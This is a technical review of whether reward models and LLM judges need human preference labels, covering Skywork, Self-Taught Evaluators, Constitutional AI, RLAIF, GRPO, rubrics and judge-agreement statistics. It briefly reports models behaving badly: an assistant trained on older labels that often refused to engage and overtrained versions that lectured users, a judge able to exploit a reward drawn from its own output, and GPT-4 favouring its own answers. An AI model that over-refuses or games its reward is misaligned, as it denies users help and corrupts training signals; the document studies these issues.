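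In a separate test of what people need in order to label well, the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. The seed model started at 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with LLM-written descriptions | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

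Before the test, the researchers checked that the three sets were about equally useful for training. Scores differed by up to 0.6 points, which is more than the gain from unaided human labels, so the true gain could easily be zero. Differences between the sets are less likely to explain the 3.2 points.

Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and an LLM to run code. The team also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those on which an annotator couldn't decide. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from checking facts rather than from human taste. The test didn't include an LLM using the same tools without a person, so it can't separate the person's contribution from that of the tools.

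An appendix compares average benchmark scores for curation with and without human guidance over all eight rounds, using an early version of the dataset. This comparison is the study's best evidence that human labels matter.

| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Curated without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
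| The same, plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| Curated with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

The advantage of human guidance grew from 2.5 points in the first round to 4.8 in the eighth. It reached 8.5 when the researchers reversed labels, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in pairs they judged to be mislabelled. Reversing labels helped a great deal with human guidance but hardly at all without it, which would make sense if the unguided process was poor at spotting wrong labels. If only about 60% of a filter's reversals are right, as with the older Skywork models, the new labels are only slightly more accurate than random ones.

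The guided training sets included the gold pairs themselves, so the comparison mixes the effect of training on human-checked pairs with the effect of showing them to LLMs. The condition without human guidance filtered its data using the best reward model from each round. If the guided process trained that model, human feedback also influenced the unguided data, and the true gap is larger.

### Human labels made with AI help

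The gold set's annotators used LLMs throughout, but Liu and colleagues call the labels human annotation because a person made the final decision. The researchers also relabeled gold pairs with several methods and counted how often each method matched the original label.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
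| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

LLMs with human guidance matched the answer key better than people with no AI help did. However, they had an advantage because the key was made in a similar way, by people who used LLMs and followed descriptions that LLMs had drafted. This objection does not undermine the finding that LLMs alone did worst, especially on subjective pairs.

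These LLMs are no longer current. The early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on millions of pairs. The team later combined all the LLMs it had used into one panel of judges and tested it on the same seven benchmarks. The panel averaged 86.0%, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model's 85.8%. A version of that reward model that was also trained with reversed labels reached 88.6%. The panel was better at recognising correct answers, while both reward models were better at predicting user votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models.

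A developer who mainly wants to reward correct answers could reasonably conclude that strong LLMs need little human guidance. The human-guided reward models were still better at predicting what users will like, though by less than two points before the reversed labels were added. They also cost far less to run than a panel of large models.

### Using a few labels to improve a prompt or a rule

A developer with only a few hundred human labels can use them to choose between versions of a judge's prompt, without changing the model's weights. They run the judge on the labelled pairs, read the cases where it disagrees with people, and change the instructions. If the judge keeps preferring long answers, for instance, the developer might add a sentence telling it to ignore length.

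A small set of human labels is enough to detect large faults in a judge, but not small improvements. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 150 of 200 pairs, and a new prompt raises this to 156. If the two prompts disagree on 30 pairs, the new one matches the human label on 18 of them and the old one on 12. Two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 36% of the time.

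Trying many prompts makes the problem worse. With 200 pairs and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.031

If a developer tried 20 equally good prompts with independent errors, the best would score about 81% by luck. In practice, prompts for the same judge make many of the same mistakes, so luck inflates the best score less. The developer can avoid this inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of labels and measuring it on another. A small sample of human labels can also be used to correct a judge's average error statistically, without changing the judge.

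OpenAI used human labels to refine rules in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers broke the desired behaviour into simple statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology or that it uses judgmental language. An LLM estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model:

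total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here each φ is the estimated probability that a statement is true, and each w is that statement's weight. Suppose an apology has a weight of 0.5 and judgmental language a weight of −1. A refusal with a 90% chance of containing an apology and a 20% chance of being judgmental gains 0.45 and loses 0.2, so its reward rises by 0.25.

The researchers labelled a small set of responses themselves and used it to tune the prompts for these estimates. Such labels are easier to get right than preferences, because whether a response contains an apology has a nearly factual answer. The harder judgment is what a good refusal looks like, which the researchers make when they choose the rules, and more labels of this kind will not reveal a bad choice.

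Skywork's retrieved examples also change an LLM's prompt and leave its weights alone, but the examples differ from pair to pair, so a large gold set remains useful. Liu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that LLMs labelled better when they had a written account of the preference to apply.

### Whether subjective judgments improve with more data

The largest experiment on this question, *WorldPM* (2025), used votes instead of paid labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues took 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and tracked the loss on three kinds of test.

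More data steadily improved the models' ability to spot planted errors and answers that missed the question. On questions with correct answers, the largest model improved on every test, while the smallest improved on none. On subjective tests, which used Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2 ratings and GPT-4 labels, no model kept improving as the data grew, and some got worse.

Style explains part of this. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer and on 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. More data gradually improved the second figure without lowering the first, so the model relied less on length. Judges who like long answers would then see it as getting worse. To test this, the researchers predicted each choice from both the reward and the style of the responses:

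P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α[r(A) − r(B)] + βZ)

Z measures the difference in length, headings, lists and bold text, and the researchers fitted α and β to the test data. Once the formula allowed for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one. More training data still didn't help. The researchers don't settle on a reason, but they suspect that the preferences of forum voters and the people in the tests also differ in ways other than style.

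This seems likely, because data more similar to the test data did help. The researchers also trained the 72-billion-parameter model without the forum votes, using three ordinary preference datasets. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes was 64.8% with 7,000 pairs, 65.1% with 100,000 and 68.1% with 800,000. Starting from the forum-trained model instead added 0.8 to 1.9 points. The datasets differ in more than size, and GPT-4 labelled the 100,000-pair set, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of more data.

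The main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model exceeded 68%, reaching 77.3% on Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 62.2% for its predecessor. In another comparison by Liu and colleagues, a set of about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes predicted other votes from the site better than any other public dataset they tried, but it did poorly on most other benchmarks. Millions of votes from one group seem to be a poor substitute for votes from the people whose preferences a developer wants to predict.

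### How many human labels developers use

Published counts range from ten thousand to millions, and they measure different things.

| Project | Human labels | Role |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, also used for Nemotron-4 | 10,681 pairs of rated responses | Train a reward model that ranks synthetic data |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons, each by 3–5 people | Train reward models directly |
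| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Fewer than 500,000 checked pairs | Guide the curation of 26 million pairs |
| WorldPM | 15 million pairs based on forum votes | Prepare a model for later preference training |

Skywork's true number of human labels is probably well below 500,000. Its team had fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, and produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. The total is about 80,000 to 120,000, or less than 0.5% of the curated set. At the team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, the labels would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000. Unpaid work by the researchers and help from LLMs kept the cost low, so another developer might have to pay much more.

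Large AI companies disclose less about their preference data. Wang, Dong and colleagues note that Meta reported more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3, Meta gave only a combined figure of 10 million examples for preference training and for teaching the model to answer by example. Lambert writes that as of 2026 nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data used to train the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI. No developer of an open model has released both its full human preference data and an account of how it collected that data.

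Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still advertising for human specialists to annotate data in 2025, although they had the strongest LLMs. But the advertisements don't show how many of those specialists compare responses. According to Lambert, developers now also use human data for writing prompts and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

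## Judges trained without new human preference labels

Several methods train judges on preference pairs that no person has labelled. They put pressure on an argument that researchers often rely on without spelling it out:

1. A judge must encode what people prefer.
2. Information about what people prefer has to come from people.
3. Therefore people must label preference pairs.

Liu and colleagues give the standard version when they write that the reward "must be inferred indirectly from pairwise human preference feedback".

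The first premise holds for any judge of open-ended writing, though not for one that only checks answers against known facts. The second is hard to dispute. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can convey what they like without choosing between two responses. They write reviews, complaints and advice, which become part of language models' training text. They can also state a principle for a model to apply, or design pairs in which one response is likely to be worse. And a developer can start from a model that learned human preferences in earlier training.

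Bai and colleagues tested how much a model learns from ordinary text. They wrote 438 pairs of responses and asked pretrained language models to pick the better one in a multiple-choice format. They compared these models with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels. Reasoning before answering helped the larger models considerably, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the reward models. The researchers had decided the right answers themselves, so the test measured agreement with one company's staff.

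### How Self-Taught Evaluators works

The best-known attempt to train a judge without new labels is by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. They started with Meta's chat model Llama-3-70B-Instruct and trained it as an LLM judge in five rounds:

1. They selected 20,582 reasoning questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.
2. Another chat model, Mixtral, answered each question. This answer became the preferred response.
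3. Mixtral then changed the question slightly and wrote a good answer to the changed version. This became the rejected response to the original question.
4. The current judge compared each pair 15 times, writing out its reasoning. The researchers kept one judgment at random from those that picked the intended winner. If none did, they dropped the pair.
5. They trained the original Llama model on the kept judgments to get the next judge, then repeated step 4 with it.

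For example, if a question asks for two species that live in the ocean, the changed version might ask for two that live in rivers. "Otter and pike" is a good answer to the changed question but a bad answer to the original.

The judge has little say over which pairs stay in the training set. If it picks the intended winner with probability p on each attempt, the chance of keeping the pair is:

P(keep) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

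A judge that guesses at random would keep 99.997% of pairs. If the intended label is wrong and the judge picks the right label nine times out of ten, the pair is still kept 79% of the time, and the judge then trains on its one mistaken piece of reasoning. The method therefore depends on steps 2 and 3 producing the right label nearly every time.

They don't always do so. In one published training example, the user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses reach 35% by the same calculation, but one calls it a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The judgment kept for training favours "percentage difference" as the more specific term, though many people would call the pair a tie.

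Using a good answer to a changed question as the bad example worked better than asking the model for a bad answer. After one round of training, the judge scored 83.8 on RewardBench with changed questions and 80.7 with deliberately bad answers. A model asked to write badly may make errors too obvious to teach the judge much, whereas a good answer to the wrong question looks plausible.

### Results on RewardBench and on human judgments

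Wang, Kulikov and colleagues tested the judge on RewardBench and on two sets of human judgments: people's votes on chatbot answers from MT-Bench and held-out ratings from HelpSteer2. They also used the same procedure to train judges on HelpSteer2's human labels, but tested those judges only on RewardBench.

| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench votes | HelpSteer2 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before judge training | 75.4 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
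| Synthetic pairs, one round | 83.9 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| Synthetic pairs, five rounds | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.0 |
| Human labels, one round | 85.6 | – | – |
| Human labels, four rounds | 87.0 | – | – |

The abstract's claim that the judge matched the best reward models trained on human labels is fair for RewardBench. The paper's other comparison is less fair, because it compares a score of 88.3 after five rounds of synthetic training with 85.6 after one round of training on human labels. Human labels did better when each method had one round, but synthetic pairs led by 1.3 points when each had several. One round of training on a mix of both scored at most 85.8, hardly better than human labels alone.

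The synthetic judge's lead also comes from one category, Chat Hard, which contains misleading responses. The final synthetic judge scored 84.2 there and the final human-label judge 77.2. Researchers made many of the Chat Hard pairs by having one response answer a slightly different question, so the test closely resembles the synthetic training data. On reasoning, the human-label judge led 85.1 to 81.0, even though all the synthetic pairs came from reasoning questions.

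The Llama judge improved by 12.9 points on RewardBench, but by only 5.5 on HelpSteer2 ratings and 1.1 on MT-Bench votes. The MT-Bench gain may be small because Llama had little room to improve, rather than because the training failed to teach human preferences. Mahan and colleagues cite earlier research in which strong LLMs agreed with people slightly more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agreed with one another. Still, after the first round the judge's RewardBench score rose by another 4.4 points while its agreement with MT-Bench voters stayed flat, so RewardBench gains are a poor measure of progress in predicting people's choices.

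### The human input in a self-taught judge

Llama had most of the judge's ability before the training began. It scored 75.4 on RewardBench, and the final judge scored 88.3. Random guessing scores 50 on both tests, so Llama started with about two-thirds of the final judge's margin over chance. On MT-Bench it started with nearly all of the margin, scoring 77.8 to the final judge's 78.9. The next version of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 82.2 on RewardBench without any judge training. That is 6.8 points higher than its predecessor, more than half of the 12.9 points that five rounds of synthetic pairs added.

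Wang, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model "already reasonably aligned" to human, legal or policy preferences. They started with Llama 3, which Meta had built using preference training, so some of the judge's ability probably came from older human labels. These experiments don't show how much came from labels and how much from ordinary text.

People also wrote the questions and the judge's instructions. The instructions list qualities to consider, including accuracy, depth and creativity, and tell the judge to ignore length. The pairs also depend on the human judgment that an answer to the question asked is better than an equally good answer to a different one. Few people would disagree, which is why one rule could label 20,000 pairs. The rule can't determine whether a grieving user wants comfort or information, because a comforting response and an informative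 one would both address the question.

The method also relied on another model, Mixtral, which wrote the responses and supplied the judgments for the first round. When Llama did both jobs, the first-round score fell from 83.9 to 81.4.

### Which labels in Constitutional AI were human

Before Bai and colleagues had a model label any responses, they trained on an assistant's corrections of its own answers. They started with a helpful assistant that would answer dangerous requests. For example, it recommended an app to a user who wanted to hack a neighbour's wifi. When the researchers told it to criticise its answer as harmful and rewrite it, it replaced the recommendation with a warning about privacy and the law. They then trained a fresh pretrained model on these revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

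The revised model then wrote the pairs of responses for a separate model to label. The counts show where people were still involved.

| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Written principles | 16 | 0 |
| Comparisons to evaluate the finished models | 18,409 | 0 |

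The harmlessness labels usually came from a pretrained model that had never been trained on preferences. When the labelling model had to reason before choosing, the researchers instead used the helpful assistant, because it wrote better explanations. The pretrained model's labels are stronger evidence against the necessity argument than Self-Taught Evaluators, where the judge started as a chat model. But each labelling prompt contained a few worked examples, so the researchers had in effect supplied a handful of harmlessness judgments.

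The labels were probabilities. If the labelling model gave response A a 70% chance of being the less harmful one, the reward model was trained towards 70%. When the labelling model reasoned first, its probabilities were all close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 60% corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so no single label could push two scores further apart than that.

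Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and about as helpful. The comparison was uneven because these crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion, whereas those who supplied the older labels were not told to penalise evasive answers. The assistant trained on the older labels often refused to engage. The result therefore shows that written principles can capture a new objective without new labels, but not that model labels would beat human labels collected under the same instructions.

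Overtrained versions lectured users or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers, so the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. Their dislike of those answers was a human preference, but it entered the training through the rewritten principles instead of through thousands of labels.

### Human and model labels on the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study first released in 2023. They took pairs that people had already labelled and relabelled them with PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model that had been trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 Large's labels, and used each to train a policy.

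People judged all the finished policies, with three raters for each item. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the table shows how often they preferred the trained policy to the one it started from. For harmless dialogue, it shows how many responses they considered harmless.

| Test | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful responses preferred | 64% | 63% |
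| Responses judged harmless | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model accuracy, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model accuracy, helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model accuracy, harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people chose the two policies about equally often. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting policy. Correcting for length lowered their win rates to 61% and 59% but did not change the gap between them.

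The last three rows show how often each reward model agreed with human choices outside its training data. The reward models trained on human labels agreed more often in all three rows, but the policies trained with them were no better. One likely reason is that the test labels came from the same datasets as the training labels, so a reward model could gain accuracy by learning those raters' habits. The people who judge a finished policy might not share those habits.

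Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared two labelling prompts for summaries. Labels from a plain prompt matched people's 76.1% of the time, and labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning matched 78.0% of the time. The reward model trained on the plain prompt's labels agreed with unseen human choices more often (77.9% against 74.2%), but raters preferred the policy trained on the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time. This comparison of two policies is only slight evidence, but it is a reason not to judge a labelling method by reward model accuracy alone.

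The experiment with model labels also used human labels. The researchers chose the labelling prompt for each task by testing candidates on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs. This probably improved the results but wasn't essential, since the policy trained on labels from the plain prompt still beat the starting policy 63% of the time on summaries.

They also tried removing the reward model. A small PaLM 2 model rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave to each number:

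score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

The researchers rescaled this to run from −1 to 1. On helpful dialogue, the model giving the ratings was identical to the policy at the start of training, yet people preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time. A model can evidently recognise better answers than it usually writes, and training on its own ratings uses some of that ability to improve its answers.

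These experiments covered everyday tasks with models that are now old. For uses such as medicine and law, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of trained human experts as the gold standard, because a labelling model can pass its biases to the policy.

### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Many newer judges are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge whenever its verdict matches the label on a pair of responses. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the dominant method.

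A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey, give the central calculation. The judge makes several attempts at the same pair, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose six of eight attempts match the label and earn 1, while the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each matching attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each of the others has −1.73. Training makes the reasoning in the matching attempts more likely and the reasoning in the other two much less likely. If all eight attempts match, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

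Self-Taught Evaluators discards failed attempts, which may waste useful information. Mahan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge only on reasoning that led to the right verdict, and its accuracy on UltraFeedback was 67.4%, about the same as before training. When they also trained it to avoid reasoning that led to wrong verdicts, accuracy rose to 73.9%. They used a different algorithm from GRPO, but the comparison supports learning from failures.

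Reinforcement learning changes how a judge learns from labels, but it still needs them. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a judge called J1 trains on synthetic pairs, with rewards for correct and consistent verdicts. Its developers call the correctness reward verifiable because a program can compare the verdict with the known label. But this comparison doesn't check whether the label is right, so if the response labeled worse is actually better, the judge is rewarded for choosing the wrong one.

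### Agreement and cheap checks as substitutes for labels

Some methods train on the judge's consistency instead of constructed labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards a judge for verdicts that agree with its current and earlier ones, and for critiques that agree in meaning. The paper says earlier methods of this kind were fragile because the judge could exploit a reward that came from its own output. The paper also calls stable training without any human feedback a major challenge.

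Training a judge on the majority vote of its own verdicts helps when its errors are random, but worsens a bias that most of those verdicts share. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two responses, but the judge picks the longer one 80% of the time. A majority vote over nine attempts would pick the longer one about 98% of the time. Training on that vote would make the judge pick the longer response even more often, and having it recheck its own verdicts wouldn't reveal the mistake.

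*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains judges for models that read both images and text. It uses agreement only for questions with a limited set of answers, where it takes a majority vote among a model's answers. For open-ended questions, it inserts errors into a response to make it worse. Limiting agreement to the first kind of question is sensible because independent attempts are more likely to agree on a correct fact than on a preference that people share.

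Automatic checks can also supply labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) used such checks to choose between several image captions and trained a reward model on the results. Using this reward model reduced captions' mentions of objects that weren't in the image by 5.1 points on a standard measure. But on VL-RewardBench, a preference benchmark for such models, it was less accurate than the reward model it replaced. It had learned what the checks measured. A developer might accept that tradeoff to get more accurate captions, but probably not if the goal is to predict people's overall preferences.

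### Rubrics, specifications and reference answers

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, often with a weight for each. A judge checks each criterion, and the policy's reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. For the question about the South African president, a rubric might give three points for naming the right person, one for advising the user to check recent sources and one for answering in a full sentence. GPT-4's answer would get all five points, while "Cyril Ramaphosa" alone would get three, for a reward of 0.6.

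Unlike the original preference label, the rubric specifies how much each feature matters, and it can be applied to thousands of responses. Someone still has to choose the weights, such as counting the right name three times as much as the advice. If a model writes the rubric, the weights depend on that model's training. OpenAI's rule-based rewards also assign weights to features such as apologies and judgmental language.

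In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned a much longer set of rules into preference pairs. They sampled 8 to 13 rules at a time from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. One model then wrote questions designed to make another model break a rule. When a judge model found a violation, the researchers used the offending answer as the rejected response. They then gave the same question to the model they wanted to train, this time with the rules in its prompt, and used its answer as the preferred response.

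The researchers made ten sets of rules and 5,700 pairs in total, then trained three models on them. Average compliance rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for a Llama model, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The main scores came from GPT-4o-mini, so they measure compliance as judged by another LLM.

Human judgment affects *Specalign* most when rules conflict. For example, a rule in favour of detailed answers may clash with one against medical advice. The researchers ranked the rules by several features in turn, starting with the stage of the conversation they govern. Between rules for the same stage, a prohibition outranks an instruction to do something. A panel comparing answers to medical questions might sometimes prefer the more detailed one. The ranking applies to every pair of answers, so a mistake in it would affect far more training data than one careless label.

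People can also supply an example of a good answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a model generates two responses and judges them using a reference answer. The method uses no preference labels, but a person who writes the reference has already decided what a good answer looks like.

### Verifiable rewards and the human work behind them

Verifiable rewards avoid the necessity argument in a different way, because its first premise doesn't apply to some tasks. A program that compares a maths answer with the known solution doesn't need to encode anyone's preferences, and neither does a test suite that runs a model's code. Yang and colleagues point out that human influence remains in each task's known answer or tests. They add that such checks are unavailable for creative writing and many open-ended questions, where several answers may be good.

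Correct answers can still differ in ways people care about. Two programs may pass the same tests while one is much easier to read. A developer who cares about readability needs a rubric or a judge in addition to the tests, and again has to decide where the preferences behind it will come from.

Yang and colleagues describe the move away from human supervision as a ladder with five levels. At the bottom, people judge individual responses. Higher up, developers reuse human judgments through a reward model, then obtain rewards without human evaluation, and then let models generate their own tasks. At the top, the models, tasks and rewards would all develop together, which the survey presents as an ideal. The ladder measures only how much work people must keep doing during training, so a model on a high level could still depend on human knowledge from millions of old preference labels.

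### Which versions of the necessity claim survive

Whether human labels are necessary for training depends on what the claim covers.

| Version of the claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A judge can't improve unless people label its training pairs | False | Constructed pairs improved Llama on RewardBench and in predicting HelpSteer2 ratings |
| Each new quality needs a large set of human preference labels | False | Bai and colleagues trained for harmlessness with 16 principles and model labels |
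| People will like a policy less if a model supplied the labels | False on three tasks | Lee and colleagues' raters liked it as much, or found it more harmless |
| Human labels help a judge predict the choices of similar raters | Supported | Lee and colleagues' reward models did better with them on all three tasks |
| A judge of open-ended answers needs some information from people | True | Every method uses human text, rules, questions or pair designs |
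| A good judge needs human preference labels somewhere in its history | Unsettled | Most starting models have had preference training |

The fourth claim matters most to a developer whose users have unusual or divided tastes. The developer can write a rule that the assistant should be concise, but written rules are unlikely to capture exactly when a particular group will want more detail. The Skywork ablations, in which human guidance improved LLM labelling, also support the claim. But the claim is about how well labels work, and it doesn't rule out other sources of information about users' tastes. A group that could describe its tastes precisely might need few labels or none.

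Settling the last claim would require building a judge from a model with no preference training and comparing it with the best judges available. Bai and colleagues' labelling model came close for harmlessness, as did PaLM 2 Large for summaries. A clean test is harder now because text collected from the web since 2022 includes answers from assistants trained on human preferences. A new model can learn from those answers what earlier labellers liked, even if its developers never train it on preference labels.

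## Checking a judge and its synthetic labels against people

A developer can train a judge without new human preference labels, but the judge's outputs can't show whether it picks the responses people prefer. Suppose two populations of users send the same prompts and receive the same pairs of responses, but have opposite preferences on every pair. A judge that matches the first population on 80% of pairs matches the second on 20%. The prompts, responses and judge outputs are the same for both populations, so any accuracy estimate calculated from them alone is also the same, and it will be off by 30 percentage points or more for at least one population.

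Real populations differ less, but the problem remains. Suppose they disagree on 20% of pairs, and the judge matches the first population on all of those. If it matches the first population on 85% of all pairs, it matches the second on 65%. The judge's confidence, its consistency over repeated attempts and its agreement with other LLMs would be the same whichever population the developer was serving.

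A developer can still detect a bad judge from its outputs alone. If people prefer one of two responses, a judge that picks a different one when the order is reversed must be wrong at least once. The argument also doesn't apply to points that can be checked directly, such as whether a response is in lowercase. The developer might also know from complaints that users want shorter answers, which would help to tell the two populations apart. But complaints don't show how often the judge matches people's choices, so the developer needs a sample of those choices to estimate it.

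### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same label. It can be high even if the judge has learned little. Suppose a developer compares a new assistant, A, with an old one, B, on 100 prompts. People prefer A's answer in 70 pairs and the judge prefers it in 80. They agree on 78 pairs, which gives this breakdown:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
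|---|---|---|
| People pick A | 64 | 6 |
| People pick B | 16 | 14 |

A judge that picked A every time, without reading anything, would have agreed with people on 70 pairs. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the people chose independently, they would both pick A in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of pairs and both pick B in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. Chance agreement is therefore 62%, and kappa is (0.78 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.42. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

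The breakdown by human preference is more useful than either summary. The judge agrees with people 91% of the time when they prefer the new assistant, but only 47% of the time when they prefer the old one. A developer who relied on this judge would overestimate the new assistant's win rate by 10 percentage points.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If people and the judge each picked A half the time, 78% agreement would give a kappa of 0.56 instead of 0.42. Comparing kappas from datasets with different proportions of labels is therefore risky. With only 100 pairs, the 78% also has a margin of error of about 8 points from random sampling alone.

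### The MT-Bench study

The claim that LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other comes largely from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The table shows agreement on answers to the first questions, before the follow-ups.

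| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% |

The researchers took GPT-4's higher figures as a sign that it usually gives the majority view. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, people agreed with one another slightly more often (67%) than with GPT-4 (66%).

The 85% figure makes GPT-4 look more reliable than it was because it excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. Excluding ties therefore removed about a third of the comparisons, including many in which GPT-4 was unreliable. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched users 87% of the time and the weaker GPT-3.5 matched them 83% of the time with ties excluded. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 54%, so excluding ties narrowed the gap between the judges from 10 percentage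 points to 4.

The models in the study also varied widely in quality, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were similar in strength, and nearly 100% of the time for the most unequal pairs. A developer comparing two versions of the same assistant should expect agreement closer to 70%.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for particular errors:

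- **Position.** They generated two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and showed them to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and usually favoured the first answer when it didn't. Claude-v1 was consistent only 24% of the time.
- **Length.** They took 23 answers containing lists and padded each list by repeating its items in other words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 2 cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21.
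- **Wrong answers.** In a test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. It made such mistakes even on problems it could solve when asked separately.
- **Self-preference.** GPT-4's own answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and Claude-v1's won about 25% more often. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers said that their data were too limited to establish a bias.

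Simple changes reduced some of these errors. When GPT-4 first solved each maths problem and then saw its own solution while judging, it accepted wrong answers in only 3 of 20 trials. Adding example judgments to the prompt raised how often it gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, from 65% to 77.5%, though the researchers warned that greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy.

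These judges are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Later researchers also compare a judge with a typical person, but with a statistical test.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A developer who learns that a judge has a kappa of 0.6 still has to decide whether that is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. It needs at least three people who have all labelled the same 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

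1. Leave out one person, say Ana.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as Ana.
3. Count a win for the judge if its share is at least as high as Ana's, and a win for Ana if hers is at least as high as the judge's. If the shares are equal, both win.
4. Test whether the judge's win rate is higher than Ana's minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model.
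5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Accept the judge if it passes against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than Ana on 20, Ana does better on 15, and they do equally well on 65. The judge wins or ties on 85% of items and Ana on 80%. The test statistic is:

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

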